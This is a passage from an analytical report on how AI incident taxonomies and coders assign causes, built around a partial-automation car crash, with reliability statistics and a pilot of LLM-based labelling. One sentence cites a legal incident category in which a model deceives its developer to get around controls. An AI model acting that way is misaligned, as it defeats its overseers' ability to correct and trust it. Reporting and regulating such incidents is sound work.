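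Much of the disagreement disappears if a record can hold several categories. A coder could tag San Antonio with distraction, driver-monitor design and missing federal standards, and researchers could count all three without treating any of them as the whole explanation. HFACS already works this way, because coders classify each factor separately. Of the four methods, only the NTSB's ranks one cause above the others, and the NTSB still publishes the others. The databases are the source of the single-label requirement, which is much easier to meet with some methods than with others.

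| Method | What it would record for San Antonio | How easily the record reduces to one label |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB ranking | Probable cause: the distracted driver's failure to respond. Contributing factors: the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position | Easily. The probable cause becomes Human, and the contributing factors disappear |
| HFACS | An attention error by the driver, with distraction, complacency and the monitor's design as preconditions. Ford's decisions fit poorly, and the basic version has no place for missing federal rules | Fairly easily. The unsafe act becomes Human if the coder ignores the other tiers |
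| AcciMap | Linked factors at every level, from the stationary Honda to gaps in federal policy | With difficulty. No factor ranks above the others, so the coder has to add a ranking |
| CAST | Inadequate control or feedback involving the driver, the monitor, Ford and NHTSA, with the reasons for each | Hardly at all. Choosing one controller discards the interactions that the analysis was meant to find |

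## What do AI incident taxonomies ask a classifier to decide?

HFACS allows for several causes because its coders classify each factor separately. Whether an AI incident database can do the same depends on the fields in its taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* contains three schemes, and the people who contributed each scheme are responsible for it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) divides such schemes into those that classify why an incident happened and those that classify what harm it did. According to the paper, there is no need to settle on one, because a repository can use several at once to answer different questions. For a joint failure, though, it matters whether a scheme can record both the person's lapse and the system's limit.

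### Entity, Intent and Timing

The causal taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository has three fields with three values each. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the Entity field records which entity, if any, "is presented as the main cause of the risk". The value is AI when the risk arises from "decisions or actions made by the AI system itself". Human covers choosing poor training data, malicious design and "improper use of AI systems". Other covers cases where the entity is neither a human nor an AI, "or is ambiguous".

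"Human" looks like the better label for San Antonio. The driver was supposed to supervise the system and did not, which is improper use. Ford's design of the cruise control was also a human action, much like choosing poor training data. The car's failure to brake fits "AI" less well, because the definition mentions decisions and actions but not omissions. Still, a coder could count driving on towards a stopped car at 74.7 mph as an action.

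Because the definition uses the word "presented", the label depends on the account of the event as well as the event itself. Following the definition, someone who read only the NTSB's statement of cause would choose Human, while someone who read only the OECD monitor's explanation would choose AI.

Human is also a very broad value, covering both the driver and Ford's engineers, so a table of Entity labels cannot show whether drivers or manufacturers need to change. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) criticises such categories as "incomplete and overly broad" because they do not separate developers from the organisations that adopt their systems. The taxonomy it proposes, based on 202 privacy and ethics incidents, adds organisational and governmental failures. A similar division would at least separate Ford from the driver, although the taxonomy was not designed for car crashes.

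None of the three values means "both". "Other" covers ambiguous cases, but "ambiguous" doesn't quite describe a joint failure. The example in the definition is a software toolchain that either humans or AI might exploit, so the reader can't tell which. But in San Antonio, the evidence shows what the driver and the car each failed to do.

Unlike the definition of Entity, the definitions of the other two fields allow for mixed cases. Intent records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and Timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each has an Other value that includes risks that may fit both descriptions.

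The San Antonio crash would be labeled Unintentional and Post-deployment, though neither label explains much about the cause. Nobody intended the Ford to hit the Honda, but Ford did intend the cruise control not to slow down, and the definition of Intent does not specify whose goal counts. The crash happened on the road, but Ford had made its design choice earlier. Someone labeling the crash could also argue for Pre-deployment, since its definition includes vulnerabilities due to coding errors.

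### Eight incidents under Other

On 12 August 2026, the Japanese version of the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed 699 incidents (71%) as AI, 281 (28%) as Human and 8 (0.8%) as Other, for a total of 988. The English version had shown the same counts on 26 July.

These counts are incomplete. The tracker in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 incidents, about 600 more than the 988 counted here. The missing incidents may well have a different mix of causes, because the Initiative reports that about half of the tracker's incidents are tagged as intentional, compared with 42% of the 988. It also reports that the share labelled Human has risen each year since 2021.

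The classifier probably labels most joint failures Human or AI, since I find it hard to believe that such failures are very rare. The database includes many incidents with partly automated cars, and 253 of the 988 come under "Lack of capability or robustness", where I would expect some cases in which a person should have caught the system's error. The definition also leads to these labels, because it asks for a main cause and offers Other only when there isn't a clear one. Timing has exactly eight incidents under Other too. If they are the same eight, Other may mostly contain reports with too little information.

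The 8 therefore can't serve as an estimate of the number of joint failures, or even as an upper limit, because the 699 and the 281 could include any number of them.

The MIT domain taxonomy, which sorts incidents by type of risk, requires a similar choice. San Antonio could go under "Overreliance and unsafe use" or "Lack of capability or robustness". Overreliance belongs to the human-computer interaction domain, which is not among the five largest. Those five account for 948 incidents, so if each incident has one domain, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harms share the remaining 40, and overreliance has at most that many, compared with 253 for lack of capability. This may be partly because the definition of overreliance is mostly about emotional or material dependence, which does not closely match a driver looking at a map.

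### Why there is no value for both

The MIT scheme was made for risks described in documents. Its developers extracted and sorted statements about AI risk from many sources, so the examples in the definitions are sentences from papers, not events. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the causal taxonomy descends from a 2016 classification of pathways to dangerous AI, and that people later applied it to incidents. They list the mismatch between "forward-looking risk categories and records of realised incidents" as an open problem.

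Someone who writes about a future risk usually has one source of danger in mind. A repository of risks could list "drivers may rely too much on partial automation" in one row, labelled Human, and "driving systems may fail to detect stationary vehicles" in another, labelled AI. Each row has one clear main cause. Both risks came true in the San Antonio crash, but the crash gets a single row and so a single label.

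### Technical causes and harms

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) specifically for incidents, where outsiders seldom know exactly what went wrong inside the system. A coder first records what the system was for, such as translation, which news reports nearly always make clear. The coder then uses earlier incidents with the same goal and expert knowledge to infer which technology was involved, and finally infers the technical causes of the failure. Each label comes with supporting passages from the reports, a written rationale, and a mark of "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (more likely than average).

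GMF lets coders assign several causes to an incident. In the first 41 incidents, they found an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident, though about half of all their labels were only potential. If the technical side alone has nearly four causes, a single label for the whole incident leaves out a lot.

For San Antonio, a coder could mark the cruise control's design and the driver monitor's incorrect assessment of the driver as known causes. The design counts because GMF includes problems in a system's design and specifications. The coder could mark a detection failure in the emergency braking only as potential, because the sensor data are missing.

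GMF, however, covers only technical causes, so it can't record the driver's distraction. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that the database also includes harms without any technical failing, such as malicious deepfakes, and suggest that coders need not apply GMF to those. This works for deepfakes, but a joint failure includes a technical failing, so coders would still apply GMF to it, and anyone who counts the results would see only the machine's part in the incident.

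The harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, is designed to decide whether an AI harm occurred. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists four necessary elements: an AI system, an entity, a harm that the entity experienced, and a link between the harm and the system, meaning that the harm "can be directly linked" to a consequence of the system's behaviour. Of 28 incidents in transport and storage, 21 met this definition. The San Antonio crash probably would too, since the Honda's driver died when a car under BlueCruise's control ran into him. As with the OECD monitor, the BlueCruise driver's lapse doesn't affect the answer.

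The middle level of CSET's autonomy field describes a system that operates independently while a human "actively observes the behavior and can override the system in real-time". BlueCruise is supposed to work this way, but that night the driver was looking at the console. Choosing this level records that he was supposed to be watching, but not that he wasn't. Choosing the level with no simultaneous oversight would suggest that BlueCruise needs none.

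A filled-in field can also make the link between an AI system and a harm look more certain than it is. Paeth and colleagues describe this link in but-for terms, asking whether the harm would have occurred without the system, and warn that the answer may be impossible to establish even when developers must report incidents. The AI Incident Database avoids the problem by requiring only an alleged harm in which an AI system "is implicated". This is a sensible rule for admitting reports, but an incident's presence in the database is therefore not evidence that AI caused the harm.

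### The OECD's list of links

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 criteria from four existing frameworks to 29, of which 7 are mandatory. One mandatory criterion is how the AI system is related to the incident. It has six options besides "other", and people are instructed to select all that apply.

| Option | Meaning | San Antonio |
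|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The system is the primary reason, through a malfunction or erroneous output | Doubtful, as the NTSB put the driver first |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary role | Yes, as in the NTSB's statement of cause |
| Failure to act | The system did not detect or respond to something it was expected to handle | Yes for the driver monitor, doubtful for the cruise control |
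| Overreliance and intentional misuse | The user depended too much on the system, or someone misused it | Yes, overreliance |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | Arguably, as operator error includes inadequate monitoring |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system worked as intended but broke the law | Unlikely, given the lack of federal standards |

A coder who selects "contributing factor", "failure to act" and "overreliance" records both the person's and the AI system's part in the crash. No other scheme discussed here makes this as easy.

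The framework groups the first three options as direct involvement and the rest as indirect. This makes the OECD monitor's verdict slightly more defensible, because the model wrote "directly" and the OECD classes failures to act as direct involvement.

The option that combines overreliance with intentional misuse is poorly designed. Its examples are a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnosis tool and an organisation that uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. These have little in common, and preventing them requires quite different measures. Respondents can explain their choice in free text, but someone who counts only the ticks will not see the explanation.

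The form also lets a coder rank the system's part in an incident as primary or secondary, but not the person's. The coder can tick human error but can't record the NTSB's conclusion that it was the main cause.

Perset and colleagues wrote the form for people submitting reports, who may know far more about an incident than a journalist does. They also want the OECD monitor to tag incidents from the media by the same criteria, so a classifier would have to choose between "failure to act" and "contributing factor" based on a few articles.

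### The causal link in law

Legal definitions instead determine when a company must report an incident. The EU AI Act counts an AI system's incident or malfunction as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or certain other grave harms. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". For a death, the deadline is 10 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The NTSB's San Antonio investigation took about two years, so it would be impractical to delay reporting until a cause is found.

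The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test, under which a causal link exists if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened, or would probably not have happened, without the AI system's incident or malfunction. The link can be indirect, as when an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly and leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis. The link still exists even though the physician failed to catch the error. The OECD lists a similar case under overreliance, and a coder using the MIT scheme would have to decide whether the tool or the physician was the main cause.

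A strict reading has the weakness described earlier. In the case of the car facing a wall, the driver's mistake would have been enough on its own, so the software fault does not count as causal and the provider need not report it.

Under the draft, the link also excludes cases due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users, but includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. Much therefore depends on what counts as unexpected. The NTSB had found overreliance in every earlier partial-automation crash it investigated, so I don't see how anyone could call overreliance unexpected now, even if a carmaker's manual tells drivers to watch the road.

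The Act does not govern a crash in Texas, and the EU regulates car safety largely through separate rules, but the Act's wording can still be tested on the San Antonio crash, though it fits awkwardly. The draft describes a malfunction as a function "not performing as intended" and an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The cruise control's failure to slow down might have been a but-for cause of the death, but it fits neither description because Ford had planned it. The driver monitor did make a type of error the draft lists, a misclassification, but its link to the death is harder to show because another alert might not have saved the Honda's driver.

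This guidance could change. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026 on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The duty to report will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Two American states have adopted a narrower definition, which would not cover BlueCruise. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), including loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. One listed incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, requires a materially increased catastrophic risk but no actual harm.

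### What a single label is good for

| Scheme | What it records about cause | San Antonio | Room for both failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Entity | The main cause, as presented | Human, or AI if the account centres on the car | No |
| GMF | Technical causes, known or potential | Cruise control design and driver monitor known, emergency braking potential | No, only the machine's |
| CSET | Whether the harm is directly linked to the system's behaviour | Probably yes, with a human overseer recorded | No, only that someone was supposed to watch |
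| OECD framework | All links that apply | Contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Whether the system directly or indirectly led to the harm | Arguable, depending on the part of the car | No, only whether to report |

On this evidence, the OECD's list is clearly better for joint failures, but Entity still has some merit because many incidents are not joint failures. The 988 incidents include 283 under malicious actors and misuse, and when a fraudster clones someone's voice to steal money, Human is a good answer to who caused it.

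Simple categories such as "human" and "AI" are also unlikely to go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". "Human" and "AI" also apply equally well to a car crash and a biased hiring tool, which helps with Mylius's aim of combining databases that used different schemes.

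Coverage is a weaker argument for limiting the classifier to one answer. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. The MIT labels now cover far more, but a language model assigns them, whereas CSET uses two human annotators per incident and GMF began with PhD-level experts. The model could tick several boxes almost as quickly as one, though tests against human coders are needed to show how accurately it would do so.

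The tool Mylius built also stores a short justification for every choice, so the text may mention the second cause even when the label omits it. Anyone who suspects that an incident labeled Human or AI was a joint failure can check the justification, although few people who use the totals will.

The obvious fix is to add a fourth value, Both, but it would need a narrow definition. The MIT scheme counts design choices and poor training data as human actions, and people design every AI system. Unless Both required a lapse by someone using or supervising the system, a coder could apply it to nearly every incident now labelled AI.

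## How often do trained people agree on the cause?

A cause label is useful for counting only if different coders would attach it to the same incidents. Researchers test this by asking two or more people to label the same material independently and measuring how often they agree, which is called inter-rater reliability. They also use this agreement as the human baseline for judging a language model, as in the pilot of the MIT tool.

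### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of incidents that both coders label the same way. Suppose two coders label each of 100 incidents as either Human or AI.

| | Coder B chose AI | Coder B chose Human |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A chose AI | 70 | 10 |
| Coder A chose Human | 10 | 10 |

Coders A and B agree on 80 of the 100 incidents. Coder A chose AI as the cause in 80 of them, so coder B could have agreed just as often by choosing AI every time, without reading the reports.

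Kappa corrects for this. Each coder chose AI for 80% of the incidents and Human for 20%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen AI for 64% of the incidents (0.8 × 0.8) and Human for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

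Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. If the coders had instead agreed on 40 incidents as AI and 40 as Human, with the same 20 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.6.

In the lopsided example, the coders agreed less often on the rarer label. Coder B agreed with 70 of coder A's 80 AI labels but only 10 of A's 20 Human labels. A count of human causes is therefore much less reliable than the 80% overall agreement suggests.

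Percent agreement means almost nothing when a label is very rare. In the MIT labels, 8 of 988 incidents were classed as Other. If a second coder also used Other eight times, but for eight different incidents, the two coders would still agree on whether Other applies for 98.4% of the incidents. Kappa would be just below 0.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes three evaluators who read 57 clinical trials and recorded whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. One evaluator never chose "community", while the others chose it four and six times.

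Zec and colleagues see this as a flaw in kappa and recommend a different measure, AC1, which is 0.88 for the same data. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes a similar complaint, that two coders expert enough to see that most cases really do belong to one class can still have a low kappa. That objection is fair when the question is whether the coders are competent overall. But someone counting a rare label needs to know whether coders can recognise it, and AC1 for Other would be 0.98 despite the eight mismatched uses. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives more useful advice for this purpose, recommending that kappa be calculated and checked for every category.

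Researchers disagree on what level of agreement is acceptable. Zec and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as high agreement and values below 0.4 as discordance. Klaus Krippendorff, whose alpha is a similar measure that also corrects for chance, required values above 0.80 for firm conclusions and accepted values from 0.67 to 0.80 for tentative ones. A result of 0.65 is therefore high agreement by Zec and colleagues' standard but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's.

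### Sorting causes that someone else has found

Ergai tested HFACS, which has 19 categories in four tiers, with 125 safety professionals who had taken a two-day course in it. Each received 95 short statements of causes from real accident reports, five for each category. One statement was that a captain had chosen to continue fishing despite predictions of severe weather. The professionals only had to choose a category for each cause, not work out what had caused the accident.

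On average, they agreed on the tier for 84.8% of the statements and on the category for 68.7%. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79 for tiers and 0.67 for categories. The correction makes little difference for categories because, with 19 of them in roughly equal use, chance would produce only about 5% agreement.

Agreement varied widely around these averages. Almost all coders (99%) put one statement under communication, coordination and planning. They spread another across 11 categories, with only 22% choosing the most common one. Alpha was 0.82 for physical environment but only 0.46 for decision errors, which coders sometimes confused with skill-based errors. Both belong to the unsafe acts tier, so confusing them lowers agreement on the category but not on the tier.

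Skill-based error, which also seemed to fit the San Antonio driver's lapse best, had an alpha of 0.56. Alpha was higher for routine violation, the main alternative, at 0.76. It was 0.68 for adverse mental state, which would cover the driver's distraction, and 0.65 for technological environment, which would cover the driver monitor.

Some coders repeated the task two weeks later. Ergai found that they agreed with their own earlier answers only slightly more than they had agreed with each other. For supervisory violations, they matched their earlier choice about 65% of the time. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from uncertainty, since a person with a settled view would have chosen the same category again.

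The statements were also clearer than a real report would be. Ergai had tried them out on graduate students and rewritten the vague ones.

Li and Harris (2005), in *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents*, used real records of 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. An instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist classified the causes independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across 18 categories, similar to the range in Ergai's study. But with only two coders, the results may depend heavily on how those two people understood the categories.

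### Finding the causes first

Coders agree much less when they also have to decide what the causes were. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008), 123 US Navy and Marine Corps aviators read an account of one of two real mishaps and chose the codes that applied. They used the US Defense Department's version of HFACS, which divides the categories into 147 detailed codes, and their training included two hours of practice with it.

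O'Connor's threshold for acceptable agreement works out to about 89% of coders making the same choice, either to apply a code or to leave it out. Among the codes that most aviators left out, 72% met that threshold in one mishap and 88% in the other. Across the two mishaps, at least half of the aviators applied each of 17 codes, and none of those codes met the threshold.

Coders can easily agree on what did not happen. O'Connor points out that if the weather, the equipment and the crew's health clearly had nothing to do with a mishap, coders can dismiss 35 codes at once. As with the rare Other label, a long list of irrelevant codes produces a lot of agreement among coders that doesn't show whether they agree on the cause.

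Attention was one of the difficult subjects. Two experts marked "inattention" as a cause in both mishaps, but only 45% of the aviators did in the first and 28% in the second. In the first mishap, 71% chose "channelized attention", which means concentrating on one thing and missing others. Some definitions also overlap. The definition of complacency mentions "an attitude of overconfidence", although overconfidence has its own code.

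Coders would have the same difficulty with the San Antonio driver, whom the NTSB described as distracted, disengaged and too reliant on the system. Under the MIT scheme, they would label all three as Human, so the broad label would remove this kind of disagreement. They could still disagree over whether the driver or the car was the main cause.

Real investigators work in teams, so in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, O'Connor and Walker (2011) divided 204 military students into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from a mishap. The groups reached at least 50% agreement on 91% of the codes they left out, but on only 15% of the codes they applied.

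The extra step is probably the main reason for the gap between these results and Ergai's. Coders who have to find the cause in a whole report can overlook it or treat it as background, whereas coders who are given the cause can only put it in the wrong category. But Ergai's coders also had much more training and chose from 19 categories instead of 147 codes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference matters.

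Coders can also disagree when they are given the causes. Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, gave the findings from 14 incident reports to three human factors specialists and four air traffic controllers, who had all taught themselves HFACS from a workbook. According to Ergai, agreement on the category was 36.1% among the controllers and 34.5% among the specialists, so expertise in human factors evidently did not help. Both figures were about half the level in Ergai's own study.

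### An argument over the evidence

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and when organisations made fewer changes to the original framework.

Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the review misrepresented three studies of the Defense Department's version, including the two described above. Overall agreement in those studies was acceptable only because coders agreed that certain codes clearly did not apply. By Burnham's count, only six of the 14 papers specifically examined agreement between coders. Five of those found HFACS unreliable, and the sixth used only two coders. The Air Force had already stopped coding two classes of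 ground mishap for this reason.

In a reply printed with Burnham's letter, Shappell argued that the 147 codes were the department's own addition and "not HFACS". Shappell also attributed the poor results in some studies to a lack of training, small numbers of accidents, and making coders identify causes before classifying them. Shappell thought Ergai's study showed that properly trained coders could reach acceptable levels of agreement. Shappell developed HFACS with Wiegmann, and both co-authored the review and the published version of Ergai's study.

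Burnham seems right about the overall figures and Shappell about the codes, since a scheme with 19 categories shouldn't be judged by how well people use 147. But having coders identify the causes first is a flaw in a study only if someone else will do that step in practice. People who label AI incidents usually start with news reports and have to work out what went wrong before they choose the main cause. Ergai's alpha of 0.67 measures agreement only on the second step.

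Training may also help less than test results suggest. Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An attribute agreement analysis method for HFACS inter-rater reliability assessment*, trained three instructor pilots and then had them code 347 Air Force accident reports. The three agreed on 72% of items in the last training check but on only 53% in a random sample of those reports. Database managers who test coders only once, at the start, could miss a drop like this.

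### Do the other methods do better?

AcciMap, which links factors at different levels, and CAST, which looks for inadequate controls, don't require analysts to choose one main cause, but analysts still have to agree on where each factor belongs. The Uber crash experiment in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* covered AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that assigns factors to a network of tasks. Thirty safety practitioners applied all three to factors that the researchers supplied.

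The researchers measured agreement by comparing ten of the analysts with one another. They used a correlation that counts both the options that two analysts chose and the options that both rejected. A correlation of 0.8 would have been strong. The median was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap.

Analysts using AcciMap disagreed most about the links between factors. A typical analyst put 57% of the factors at the same level as a colleague had, but drew only 27% of the colleague's links. One analyst's map is therefore weak evidence that a link exists. For San Antonio, analysts might well disagree about whether to link the missing federal standard to Ford's attention timer.

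CAST's better result deserves limited weight because the analysts had only 17 factors to place, compared with 37 for AcciMap, and received a finished control structure that a real investigator would have to draw. Even so, when all 30 analysts repeated the analysis a month later, their new results had an average correlation of only 0.47 with their earlier ones.

*Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (Goode, Salmon and colleagues, 2017) added a fixed set of codes to AcciMap. Eleven people who run outdoor activities were given a list of factors from four incident reports and coded it twice. They agreed on 68.8% of the factors the first time and 73.9% the second when using 14 broad codes, and on 58.5% and then 64.1% when using 107 detailed ones. Goode and colleagues concluded that the scheme was not yet reliable enough. The broad-code results are close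 to those of Ergai's coders, so agreement of around 70% may be typical when people sort supplied causes into one or two dozen categories.

### Tests on AI incidents

The closest human test of a label like Entity is in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), for which Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Two team members coded the incidents independently. They gave each incident one primary failure mode, and if a report described several failures, they chose the one most directly connected to the harm. In a random sample of 150 incidents, before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode.

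Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional, because an agreement score of 0.67 is at the bottom of Krippendorff's range for tentative conclusions. Coders had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use. The distinction depends on the person's intent, which news reports may not reveal.

One of their cases comes close to a joint failure. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore identified a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders labeled the system's unreliability as the primary failure mode. The school did not require a person to confirm the alarm before an armed response, but this counts only as a contributing failure and is not included in the totals. Even if two coders agreed completely on the primary label, a reader of the totals would not learn that this check was missing.

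Studies of technical faults report higher agreement. In *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), two researchers coded 150 failures of systems that combine several AI components. They reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their codes, so the figure does not measure independent agreement. The study also included only incidents with a documented root cause, so somebody had already found the cause of each one.

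*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that Bajaj and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 AI incidents into six classes of failure and chose the same class every time, for a kappa of 1.00. The engineer had only the definitions and the incident descriptions, not Bajaj's labels. Bajaj discloses that the engineer also wrote a related paper that *Evaluation Blindness* cites.

The two raters agreed on all 20 incidents, which is good evidence that they do not often disagree. If they agreed on only 86% of such incidents overall, they would have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. That rate corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.82. The true kappa could plausibly be that low, though 0.82 is still high.

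The sample provides much less evidence about difficult incidents. The engineer identified four ambiguous ones, including an error by a Waymo self-driving car. Two coders who agreed on only half of all ambiguous incidents would still agree on four in a row one time in 16. The Waymo choice was also easier because the description already gave a gap in testing as the cause.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for 31 failures in services that run AI models, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00. A kappa of 0.75 would support only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

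People can also agree on Bajaj's class for a joint failure without having any view on whether the person or the AI system was the main cause. In one of the incidents, ChatGPT invented six court decisions and a New York lawyer cited them in a brief without catching the error, so this is a joint failure. Bajaj puts it under Safety and Compliance because a high-stakes use lacked a way to verify citations.

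### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Reliability measures whether coders give the same answer, not whether that answer is correct, which is validity. Two coders who read only the NTSB account of the San Antonio crash would probably agree on Human, while two who read only the OECD account would probably agree on AI. If the crash had only one main cause, at least one pair would be wrong.

Shared training can have the same effect as shared reading. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes an earlier study of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. Analysts using CAST found 65% of the same causes as each other, and analysts using AcciMap found 38%. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. Agreement among people trained in one method is therefore weak evidence that they have found all the important causes. The low overlap does not prove that either method was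 wrong, because they look for different things.

Choosing labels for their reliability could even make the statistics less valid. In a healthcare study that the same paper describes, three teams using AcciMap agreed more about the people and processes directly involved than about organisational factors. Ergai's coders, who were given the causes to classify, had an alpha of 0.80 for the organisational tier, so organisational causes may be harder to find than to classify. A database that kept only the causes coders reliably found in reports would probably include the San Antonio driver but omit some of Ford's decisions.

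Researchers usually test validity by comparing coders with experts. O'Connor's two experts chose 47 codes across the two mishaps, and the aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on only 15. Goode's coders did better, matching the scheme's creators on about three-quarters of the broad codes. But experts can also be wrong, and O'Connor's experts settled on their answers by discussion, so the published list doesn't show where they had disagreed.

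If each incident has one correct label, disagreement between coders sets a minimum number of errors. In the example with 100 incidents, the two coders differ on 20, and at least one of them must be wrong each time, so they made at least 20 errors. They could also have made the same error on any of the other 80. But a joint failure may not have one correct label. If one coder chose Human for San Antonio and the other chose AI, both might have understood the crash but had no way to record a joint failure.

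## How closely do language models match human coders?

Trained people often disagree about causes, so there is no definitive set of correct answers for scoring a language model. Researchers mostly test whether a model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Recent models often pass this test, but few studies have applied it to the main cause of an AI incident, and the one most relevant to the Entity label covers only 10 incidents.

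### How the MIT tracker labels an incident

Mylius described the pipeline in April 2025. For each incident, the tool sent two requests to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. For the first, the model summarised the raw reports, listed the harms, and chose the risk domain, the subdomain and the causal labels (Entity, Intent and Timing). For the second, it rated how severe the harm was in each of ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. The tool also gave a short justification for every choice, and it gave each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information.

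For the severity ratings, the model received only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. But it chose the cause labels in the same request in which it read the reports, so an article that blamed the driver or the car could sway its choice. The definition of Entity may even call for following the article's account, since it refers to what is "presented as" the main cause.

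Mylius spot-checked some results and estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating 1 or 2 points away from a human's. He gave no such estimate for the cause labels.

The pipeline has changed since then. The 2025 tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, but in June 2026 the tracker was still running on Sonnet 4, although Sonnet 4.6 was available. Users of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident timeline can now group incidents by their impact on national security, which was not among the original ratings. The Initiative also lists possible causes that the model identified for each incident. This matters for joint failures because a list can include both the driver's distraction and the car's failure to brake. By November 2026 the Initiative credited the labels to a pipeline from Arcola AI without naming the model, so it is unclear whether the pipeline still uses the two-request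 design.

### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested the labels on 10 incidents, one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and classified each incident separately. They followed the same instructions as the model and used no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. Eight models classified the same incidents, and the Initiative compared their answers with the consensus.

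The Initiative used a weighted kappa for ratings with a natural order, such as severity. This measure penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so ratings of 1 and 4 for the same incident count nine times as much as ratings of 1 and 2. For unordered labels, including cause, the Initiative counted exact matches.

| Taxonomy | Ratings | Measure | Models compared with the human baseline, original prompt |
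|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Weighted kappa (0.31 between the reviewers) | Several models above it |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa (0.56 between the reviewers) | Much worse, with four of the eight models below 0 |
| Domain | 10 | Exact matches | Most close to it, one clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Exact matches | Some about one incident below |
| Cause | 30 | Exact matches | All eight comfortably above |

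The Initiative then tried to fix the EU AI Act ratings. It had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning, especially where their ratings differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. It tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies.

That result is weak evidence about other incidents, because the clarifications came from disagreements over these 10 incidents and the Initiative tested them on the same 10. The Initiative recognises the problem and plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for checking. The problem doesn't affect the causal result, which all eight models achieved with the original prompt.

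The Initiative also ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure how often it repeated its own answer. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average across the five taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. A tracker built on Haiku 4.5 would change many of its labels between runs. High consistency doesn't prove accuracy, though, since a model that labelled every joint failure "AI" would be perfectly consistent.

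After the pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced a larger validation study and said it would relabel the whole database with a better model and prompt. In November 2026, it was still telling users that it had not completed a systematic validation study. Elsewhere on the tracker, it says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other, and it promises an article. For now, that claim seems to be based on the pilot's 10 incidents.

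### Was cause really the easiest label?

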